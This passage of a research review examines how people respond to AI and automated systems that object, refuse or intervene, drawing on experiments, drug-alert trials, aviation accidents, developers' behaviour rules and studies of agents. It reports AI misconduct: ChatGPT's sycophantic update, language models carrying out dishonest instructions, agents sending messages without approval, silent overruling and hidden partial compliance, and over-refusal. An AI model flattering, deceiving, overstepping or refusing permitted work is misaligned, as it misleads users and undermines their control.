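The 2026 paper appears to include the 12 groups from the 2025 paper, because its averages for the groups with counterarguments match the earlier ones to two decimal places. The two papers therefore should not count as separate evidence that juniors like counterarguments. Only 12 juniors experienced each kind of AI, so the size of every effect in the table is uncertain.

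The AI's counterarguments seemed to make some participants feel less alone in disagreeing. One said that because the AI also dissented, "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." Nemeth describes this effect, in which one challenger breaks the majority's unanimity. But the counterarguments changed how the juniors felt more than how they acted, since they wrote no more messages than before.

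### Novice designers facing pushback

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, studied people working alone, some of whom faced disagreement from an imagined group voiced by an AI. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students reviewed their own work, a third followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the site's users, and a third received objections from the AI on behalf of people such as city staff or older residents. The researchers chose novices partly because novices increasingly use chatbots that tend to agree with them.

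| Average per student | Own review | Written steps | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

One student proposed a chatbot that would answer every question online. After the AI objected that some older people don't use computers or smartphones, the student changed it to pass people on to the city's call centre. The change looks like an improvement, but nobody outside the experiment judged the finished designs, so the results show more rethinking and editing, not better websites. The written steps produced nearly as many edits as the AI did and just as much reconsideration, which suggests that much of the benefit came from thinking about other users rather than from having an opponent.

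Students could also tell the AI which ideas to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did so. Some protected their plan to use a chatbot, for example, because they thought its benefits outweighed the risks. Protecting an idea meant overriding objections before hearing them, which kept the students in charge but also let them shield the ideas they were most attached to. Han and Martelaro also warn that designers may treat an idea as tested once it has survived an argument with a machine.

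### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Did people know about the AI? | Could it vote? | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | No | No | Better individual answers in one task of three |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Worse with even one poor AI |
| Chiang and colleagues | Yes | No | Slightly better with one advocate of four |
| Córdova and colleagues | Yes | No | Much better, with several kinds of help |
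| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Han and Martelaro | Yes | No | Not measured |

The devil's advocates disagreed because they were instructed to. Chiang and colleagues' chatbot argued against RiskComp whether RiskComp was right or wrong, so its objections gave the group no information about the case. It could help only by making people think again. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator also had no facts to offer, but the group members did, and the task rewarded them for sharing those facts. This may be why the gain was much larger in that task than in predicting reoffending, where everyone saw the same profile and discussion could not turn up new evidence.

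The bridge experiment comes closest to testing an AI that has better information than the group. A good AI's vote was useful there because the AI often identified a better change than the student did. None of the devil's advocate experiments gave the AI a relevant fact that the people lacked, as a guide robot has when it has seen a car and its user hasn't.

Whether people know they are dealing with an AI probably also matters. Yan and colleagues' participants could take the contrarian AI for a person who sincerely disagreed with them, which might make its arguments more persuasive and more hurtful. Lee and colleagues' seniors knew they were reading an AI and could dismiss it. The AIs also differed in tone. Lee and colleagues' AI asked gentle questions, while the contrarians used more negative and moralising language than the human participants did. However, Yan and colleagues found that such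 differences in wording explained little of the loss of psychological safety, so tone may not be the explanation. Running the same contrarian with and without an AI label would show how much the disguise contributed.

An AI that makes poor judgments can do more harm if it has a vote. Groups can ignore a devil's advocate that argues badly, as some of Chiang and colleagues' participants did, with some lost time and irritation, but they can't ignore a vote that decides the result. A vote also gives a well-informed AI influence even when senior members dismiss its arguments.

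### From disagreement to refusal

Disagreement can help a group even when it is wrong, because people may discover something while answering it, so an AI that argues at random may still be a tolerable devil's advocate. A refusal has much less of this benefit. The invented team makes 100 requests, two of them harmful, and loses 50 minutes to each harm. An AI that declined ten requests at random would prevent 0.2 harms on average, saving ten minutes. Handling the ten refusals at a minute each would use up that saving. If each false refusal instead took ten minutes to handle, the team would lose about 88 minutes overall.

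If an AI argues against a plan, the group can still go ahead after losing a few minutes, but if it refuses a task, someone has to do the job another way or persuade the AI to do it. None of these experiments measured how often people would override an AI that held up their work, or whether a junior member would dare to override one that a senior member agreed with.

The findings about how people react are more likely to carry over. For example, people may discount an objection because it comes from a machine. If people respond to the ward robot's warning about low blood pressure as they did to the AI in Lee and colleagues' experiment, a junior nurse with the same concern would do better to raise it in person than to leave it to the robot.

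Being outvoted is closer to a refusal than being contradicted is, because the person's proposal does not go ahead. But the bridge team immediately makes another change and carries on, whereas when the robot declines to help the patient out of bed, the patient is still in bed and the nurses have to agree on what to do next.

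## Field evidence from medical and aviation systems that block or redirect people

For decades, hospitals and airlines have used machines that block or redirect people. Most apply fixed rules and have no model of what their users are trying to do, so they are not AI teammates. They matter here because people used them in real work, where investigators could record delayed treatments, saved aircraft and deaths.

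### A trial of blocked prescriptions

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom and colleagues tested software that blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. Their randomized trial began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006, and they published the results in 2010. Almost 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, worked either with this "nearly hard stop" or under the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

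*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes two ways clinicians could get past the block. They could phone the pharmacy or state in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have set one off | 194 | 148 |
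| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

The hard stop changed prescribing a great deal, although measuring the response within ten minutes may overstate its advantage, because the alert appeared immediately and a pharmacist may not have phoned by then. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

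The software also delayed drugs that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The university's ethics board considered these delays serious enough to stop the trial after six of its planned seven months. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four patients came to harm. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to run the trial because it was so sure the alert would work.

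The alert's wording may have contributed. Clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic saw an instruction to contact the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin saw only an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first. Strom estimated that about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs together, sometimes for good reason. A physician ordering warfarin for a patient who needed both could have phoned the pharmacy, but the alert did not include this option.

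The trial measured what clinicians did but not whether patients were better off. If clinicians in the hard-stop group had dropped orders at the other group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. The 85 extra dropped orders involved at most 52 patients, four of whom had delays. Whether the hard stop did more good than harm depends on how many of the other patients would have bled, and Strom and colleagues did not count bleeds. The trial therefore gives an override rate for the break-even formula but no value for the harm. The hospitals went back to having pharmacists phone clinicians.

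### How often clinicians override alerts

Most prescribing software only warns clinicians, who usually proceed anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of these alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%, so the 90% in the earlier invented example was high but realistic.

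It is much less clear how often clinicians are right to override alerts. In the same review, the share of overrides that researchers judged inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that this depends partly on the type of alert. Reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but 0% to 95% of interaction alert overrides. In two of the studies, both in intensive care units, clinicians overrode about nine in ten interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 82% of those overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. Differences that large probably reflect the reviewers' criteria and which alerts each hospital had switched on as much as the clinicians' decisions.

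Clinicians can have a high share of appropriate overrides without checking the alerts. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study in an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. A physician who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 93% of the time but missed all 28 appropriate ones. By the break-even formula, such alerts are worth having only if the benefit of heeding a correct one is at least 14 times the burden of dealing with each alert.

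*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. But a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are acting out of habit. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override can also reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

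Few studies have measured how drug interaction alerts affect patients. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight suitable studies in 35 years of literature, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed prescribing. The odds of the harm they were meant to prevent were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the results are compatible with a useful benefit or with none.

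Stronger blocking changes what physicians do. Software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai flags prescriptions, which the hospital sorts into three levels. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how many prescriptions at each level the hospital never issued.

| Level | What the physician had to do | Prescriptions flagged in 2024 | Not issued |
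|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The levels covered different kinds of problem, so blocking alone does not explain the contrast. The study also counts every stopped prescription as a success, because the software's own rules define which prescriptions are "irrational". In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. It may have been missing thousands of bad prescriptions before the change, or it may have started flagging some acceptable ones, and the interception rate would look good in either case.

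Pharmacists' reviews of disputed warnings give some idea of how often the software was wrong. If a physician gave a reason for ignoring a warning while a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the prescription went through. Pharmacists ruled on 1,089 prescriptions and approved 80% of them. This suggests that many physicians who disputed a warning had good reason to, although the reviews covered only disputed warnings and pharmacists may have deferred to physicians because they had so little time.

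### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from a fighter pilot for a few seconds. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft into a steep climb and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014, mainly to protect pilots who have blacked out in a tight turn or lost their sense of which way is up.

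Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. He was less than four seconds from the ground when an automated system pulled the jet up.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), this was not enough because the warnings were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot could not respond to them, and a conscious one might misread them or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. The clear warning that Shneiderman prefers therefore fails for these pilots, as it does for a blind person at a kerb.

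The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes so that needless interventions would be rare, though they expected it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record. Prescribing software often makes the opposite trade-off, catching as many risks as possible but raising many false alarms.

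To find out how long the system could wait before acting, researchers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. As a made-up example, pilots on a certain approach might consider any recovery a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system would then have a "nuisance budget" of 1.5 seconds in which to act. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly for fighters because a jet flying level at 500 feet may be safe, while one diving steeply at 3,000 feet may have almost no time left.

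According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures as minimums when she announced in December 2026 that Israel would install the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. All these figures come from organisations that developed the system.

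The individual cases are nevertheless persuasive, because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground has little chance of recovering alone. It can be harder to tell exactly how much the system contributed. The student's instructor didn't learn that the system had acted until they watched the cockpit recording. Popular Science reports two other cases in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving their lives.

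A count of saves also leaves out how many hours the aircraft flew and how often the system intervened needlessly. Colonel Pete Mapes, whose 2003 review helped revive the programme, had rejected an earlier accident study because it lacked the flying hours needed to calculate an accident rate. The test programme does not supply this information. It recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, but over only 103 flights, so the test crews must have triggered them on purpose.

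Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. Its ability to avoid false alarms mattered most to them. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen for themselves, and a pair of arrows on the cockpit display that move together as the system gets closer to acting. Pilots already knew the system's manoeuvre from training. The interviews captured the attitudes of experts who had watched the system work many times, and there was no comparison group. Pilots can switch the system off, so how often squadron pilots do so would be a better measure of reliance.

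Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might fly more aggressively if they trust the system to always save them, and that they could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. If they did, some saves would be from dangers the system had encouraged.

### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, gives instructions but leaves the flying to the crew. When two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate over a radio link to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's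 crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller did not know which advisories TCAS had issued to the crews, and he repeated his own instruction to descend. He had not given the Boeing any instructions, so under his plan it would have stayed level.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
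|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Aircraft separate | Aircraft separate |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Aircraft collide | Aircraft probably separate |

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. Neither instruction was wrong in itself, so the quality of TCAS's advice doesn't explain the collision. German investigators found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's crew had reason to think that the controller's instructions took priority.

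In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Engineers later improved the software so that TCAS is better at reversing its advice when one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

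This order of precedence makes sense because in those last seconds TCAS has more recent information than the controller and can coordinate both aircraft. But it works only if everyone knows it. If one crew on a ward obeyed the robot and another obeyed the charge nurse, they could undo each other's work in the same way, even if both plans were sound.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS measured the nose's angle with a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

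On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with the crew, who eventually cut the electric power to the tail controls and landed safely. Their fault report did not mention cutting the power. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They brought the nose back up more than 20 times but did not cut the power, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

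By the time of the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, Boeing and US regulators had told airlines how pilots should respond. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the tail manually. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

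Pulling back on the control column, the crews' most natural response, did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, doing so stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had designed MCAS to continue. The redesigned version compares readings from two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack is too high. It can no longer push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the column alone.

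### What separated success from failure

The strongest evidence supports giving people an override that they know about and can use. The two Lion Air crews faced the same fault in the same aircraft a day apart, and the crew that found the override survived. A third pilot may have helped them find it, so even this comparison isn't perfect. The Ethiopian crash shows that a crew can know about an override and still be unable to use it in the conditions where they need it. The override path that Slavkovik and colleagues demand is therefore only a minimum.

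How easy an override should be depends on how much time the user has. Strom's team deliberately made theirs inconvenient because clinicians dismiss most alerts they can clear with a click. A physician can usually spare five minutes to phone the pharmacy, but a pilot whose aircraft is pitching down cannot. The trial's four delays suggest that even the phone call can be too inconvenient, though Strom and colleagues did not compare it with an easier override.

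Überlingen shows that people can die when nobody has settled whether to follow the machine or the person. It is not evidence that the new rule works, because training and software also changed, and mid-air collisions between airliners were already very rare. The 737 MAX crashes are a reason not to apply the TCAS rule everywhere, since a rule that put the machine first would have made them more certain.

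The 737 MAX shows that a single bad sensor can make a safety system dangerous. The other cases fit the view that accurate systems succeed, but they can't establish how accurate a system needs to be. Test pilots said they trusted Auto GCAS because it gave few false alarms, which is evidence about their attitudes. Nobody has compared two versions of it in service with different false-alarm rates.

The argument for intervening rarely has the weakest support. Auto GCAS rarely acts and pilots trust it, while drug alerts are constant and clinicians ignore them, but the two also differ in accuracy and stakes. A TechTarget report on a review of hospital hard stops mentions one study that linked clinicians' acceptance to how rarely the stops occurred. Strom's hard stop was also rare, with only 55 of the 985 clinicians assigned to it ever triggering it, but its effect still faded within months.

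People also get little practice with a machine that almost never intervenes. Most 737 MAX pilots would never have experienced a faulty activation of MCAS in their careers. Before letting the aircraft fly again, US regulators required its pilots to practise handling one in a simulator, including moving the tail by hand.

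## Evidence from AI assistants and agents in use

People ask general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude for almost anything, so developers cannot list the requests an assistant should decline the way drug alert designers can list the prescriptions an alert should stop. The developers instead publish general rules and train the assistant to apply them.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

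*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave. OpenAI announced the latest version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with its predecessor and found the order of authority among its rules fundamentally unchanged. The *Model Spec* of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI) sets out that order in detail.

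| Situation | Claude, January 2026 | OpenAI's models | OpenAI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants a task done in a way the model thinks unwise | Voice concerns, then do it the user's way | Point out overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the user | October 2026 |
| The model will do or can do only part of the task | Make clear what it is leaving out | State what it cannot do, then follow the remaining instructions | October 2025 |
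| The rules forbid the request | Decline openly, with or without a reason | Refuse, or give a "safe completion" | October 2025 |

Both companies want the assistant to object and then comply in most disagreements about the user's own affairs. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude considers poor, Claude can object but should then attempt the fix as asked. Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to refuse without considering alternatives or to ask more questions than a simple task needs.

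In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email and may later regret it. The model can mention the possible regret, but it should not act on its guess about what the user will eventually want as if the user had already decided. This rules out silently overruling an order, which the robot in the simulations by Milli and colleagues did.

A "safe completion" is an answer that helps as much as the safety rules allow. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, information that could be used for a school project or a bomb. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess the purpose, but a safe completion could explain the general principle and leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI reports that models trained this way were safer and more helpful than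 models trained to refuse.

Safe completion resembles the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues recommended, but their version hid that the chatbot was withholding something. Anthropic's rules forbid Claude from hiding this. Claude may withhold its reasons, but it must be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Under this rule, the office assistant that did not email the personnel summary and did not say so would have acted wrongly, even if its user was satisfied.

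The Model Spec also sets out who can override a refusal. It ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that a user can change just by implying a different preference. A user can therefore override a refusal based on a default but not one based on a fixed rule. Slavkovik and colleagues based the right to override on the reason for refusing, while OpenAI bases it on who made the rule. Under both schemes, the machine decides which reason or rule applies, so its mistake can stop a user from overriding a false refusal. When two fixed rules conflict, the 2025 version requires the model to do nothing, which suits a guide robot at a kerb but not a nurse robot whose patient is in cardiac arrest.

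Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules to guide Claude. Askell and colleagues accept that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable, which could make Claude harder for a team to coordinate with. Both companies distinguish declining a task from resisting a person who wants to halt one. Claude can refuse to act, but Anthropic does not want it to undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop.

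On September 12, 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version moved the rule on side effects from the fixed level to the user level, so users can now waive it.

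These documents are evidence of what the companies intend. Each company warns that its models do not always behave as described. Neither document reports whether people get better results with an assistant that follows the rules.

### Choosing between two answers

Some evidence on how people react to refusals comes from LMArena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two language models and pick the better one. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025, London School of Economics) uses these votes to estimate a discrete choice model, a statistical method for inferring what people value from the options they pick. It covers users' decisions about whether to make a safe or a risky request and which language model gives the best answer, allowing for the chance that a language model refuses.

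Proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, gave better answers and held more of the market than open-source models, but they refused more often. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that these refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky requests. If every model had to follow the same policy, the proprietary models could gain a larger share.

People can also override a refusal by switching to another assistant, which the laboratory experiments don't allow for. If one assistant refuses to write phishing emails and a second one complies, the first refusal has prevented nothing. In the break-even formula, that refusal counts toward v, the share of refusals that people override. People have less reason to switch after a refusal of the guide-dog type. A programmer whose assistant declines to run a command because it would erase the customer database will probably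 be glad of the warning, and won't look for another assistant to run it.

A more basic problem with using votes between two answers as evidence about teamwork is that a correct refusal can count against an AI as much as a mistaken one. Take the invented AI that receives 100 requests and declines 1.8 harmful and 4.9 harmless ones, saving its team about 83 minutes. Suppose it competes on such a site against an identical AI that never refuses, and that users always prefer an answer to a refusal and otherwise split evenly. The refusing AI would win about 47 votes and lose 53. Even if it declined only the harmful requests, it would still lose more often than it won.

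Users of comparison sites may sometimes vote for a well-explained refusal. Their votes measure whether people will choose a product, which developers need to know. But users vote before they use the answer, and nobody records whether the code ran, whether the email caused offence or how long the user spent finding help elsewhere. Users may also type risky requests just to see what the models do, so their requests on these sites could differ from those they make at work.

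### Agents that ask first

Asking before acting matters more when an assistant can send emails and spend money. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. In sessions of about 45 minutes, the students asked it to find a payment deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

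After each task, students rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Of the five tasks, the email task had the lowest trust (3.10) and the strongest wish to be asked (4.65). The assignment check had higher stakes but did not get the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. They also describe "delegation regret", in which students were unhappy that the agent had acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success.

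The comparison between the email and the assignment check is weaker than it looks. The researchers classed both tasks as irreversible, but in the assignment check the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before anyone submitted it. The email was the only task in which the agent's action reached another person. Students may have accepted advice more readily than action. With one task of each kind, the study cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of writing to a professor.

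The students' wish to be asked is also a stated preference, and the agent used a test email account and fictional documents. The study did not compare students whose agent asked with students whose agent went ahead, so it cannot show whether asking would have produced better emails. We also do not know how long the preference lasts. Someone who wants to approve a first email may feel differently about the fiftieth, as physicians do about drug alerts.

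*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) found that frequent interruptions were already a problem with two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Thirty-one people who were new to such agents spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, while thinking aloud. They generally succeeded and were impressed, but the agents' communication overwhelmed them, did not suit their different ways of working, and often did not match what they thought the agents could do.

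Both agents let a person take over partway through, and Operator needs this for steps such as signing in to a website. Handing work back is a partial refusal, and it can be hard to recognise because a user who sees the agent stop has to work out whether it has finished, has broken down or is waiting for them, much like the worker looking at a motionless robot arm. Shome and colleagues conclude that agents lack the metacognitive abilities needed for productive collaboration, which would include recognising when they need help. The study deliberately didn't have anyone do the tasks without an agent, so it shows where the collaboration failed but not whether people would have done better alone.

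### A test of holding messages for approval

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (September 2026), Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues measured how often an agent oversteps and how often it completes its task. They work for Wajo, a company that sells a personal assistant called Fo. They gave the assistant errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends, each with an inbox, and simulated the user as well.

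Some errands contained a trap, such as a simulated user writing "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they had not approved for sending. The assistant should ask before sending it, and the simulated user then says no. In a matched control, the simulated user says yes, and the assistant must send the message. An assistant that refused everything would pass every trap but fail the controls, so the design detects both missed and false refusals. Few of the experiments with people and refusing robots test for both.

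Olieslagers and colleagues compared Fo, which has its own instructions and guardrails, with three foundation models that had the same tools but only basic instructions. They also tested Fo without the guardrails, which hold certain messages until the user approves them and remove private details from other messages.

| Version | Traps with a violation | Controls passed | User replies per trust task | Errands completed |
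|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three basic models | 25% to 41% | 94% to 95% | 0.23 to 0.50 | 50% to 64% |
| Fo without guardrails | 12% | 93% | 0.77 | 70% |
| Fo with guardrails | 6% | 91% | 0.82 | 71% |

The guardrails halved violations, from 20 in 173 runs to 10 in 172, and added only about one user reply per 20 tasks. Most of the extra replies came from the rest of Fo's design, which made the assistant ask more often than the basic models did, for instance when a booking required an unexpected deposit. That part of the design also prevented more violations than the guardrails did.

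Holding messages accounts for less of the guardrails' benefit than one might expect. On traps about contacting people without permission, the share of runs with no violation rose only from 91% to 93%. On traps about private information, it rose from 79% to 91%, and the guardrail usually worked by deleting the private detail. In most of the messages it changed, however, the guardrail wrongly removed something the user had asked to share, such as their own travel dates. No graded result suffered, but recipients sometimes lacked information they needed. Like the invented AI with its 6.7 refusals, the guardrail could be useful even though most of its interventions were wrong.

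How useful the guardrails would be in daily life depends on how common the traps are. If one errand in 50 contains a trap, the guardrails would prevent about one violation in 1,000 errands, but about 20 more errands would fail and the user would have to send about 20 more replies. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the controls closely resemble traps and ordinary errands would set off the guardrails less often. The two-point difference on the controls could also be chance. The decision to use the guardrails also depends on how bad a violation is. An unwanted email to a second restaurant is a nuisance, whereas telling a group of friends about a relative's diagnosis could do lasting harm.

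Olieslagers and colleagues use "trust rate" for the share of runs without a violation, which measures one part of performance, although no person rated their trust. They also graded their own product, Fo. They read every violation their graders had flagged and judged that none of Fo's was a clear harm, while each basic model had 15 to 34 clear harms. An outside team might have judged clear harm differently.

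The main reason for caution about these results is that the user is simulated. It is given a precise intention, answers truthfully, and never approves a message without reading it. It also has no competing tasks. A real user might be in a meeting when the assistant asks about an email to the landlord, and might approve it three hours later after only a glance. If users approved held messages as readily as clinicians override drug alerts, the guardrail would mostly delay unwanted emails rather than stop them. The study's count of replies is useful, but only an experiment with people could show how long replies take and whether they are right.

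### Assistants that agree too readily

An assistant that objects too little can also look better than it is. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

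The way OpenAI had trained and tested the model was part of the cause. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. This is the strongest example from a product in use of user ratings failing to match quality. Developers still draw on users' reactions. OpenAI's release notes for March 3, 2026 credit user feedback for an update that reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Users who never knew they needed a caveat can't report that it was missing, though they are well placed to report one that annoys them.

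In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who used a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

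Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with political topics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, across three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased.

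If people see disagreement itself as bias, an AI teammate that objects for a good reason starts at a disadvantage. However, both papers measured attitudes and intentions. Some participants may have been right in their quarrels, and people who become less certain about politics do not necessarily become more accurate. Yan and colleagues' contrarian AIs are better evidence that opposition can improve an answer, though only in one of three tasks.

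*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines requests that harm people other than the requester. In the main task, participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. They could have another person or a machine do the reporting. When participants gave written instructions, they did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

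The models in that study are now several generations old, so its compliance rates are weak evidence about current assistants. Its comparison with people is still valuable, because machines that refuse requests are usually compared with machines that obey. Human colleagues sometimes refuse, and an organisation that replaces them with software may lose a check it didn't know it had. The loss would not show up in the results of the person giving the order, since in the study a machine that lied about the die roll earned its user more money.

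Köbis and colleagues also varied how people gave instructions. Some people set a general goal, such as putting profit ahead of accuracy, without telling the machine exactly what to report. People asked for more cheating this way than when they had to spell out the rule. Because they never explicitly asked the machine to lie, a machine that checked only the wording of its instructions would not have declined them.
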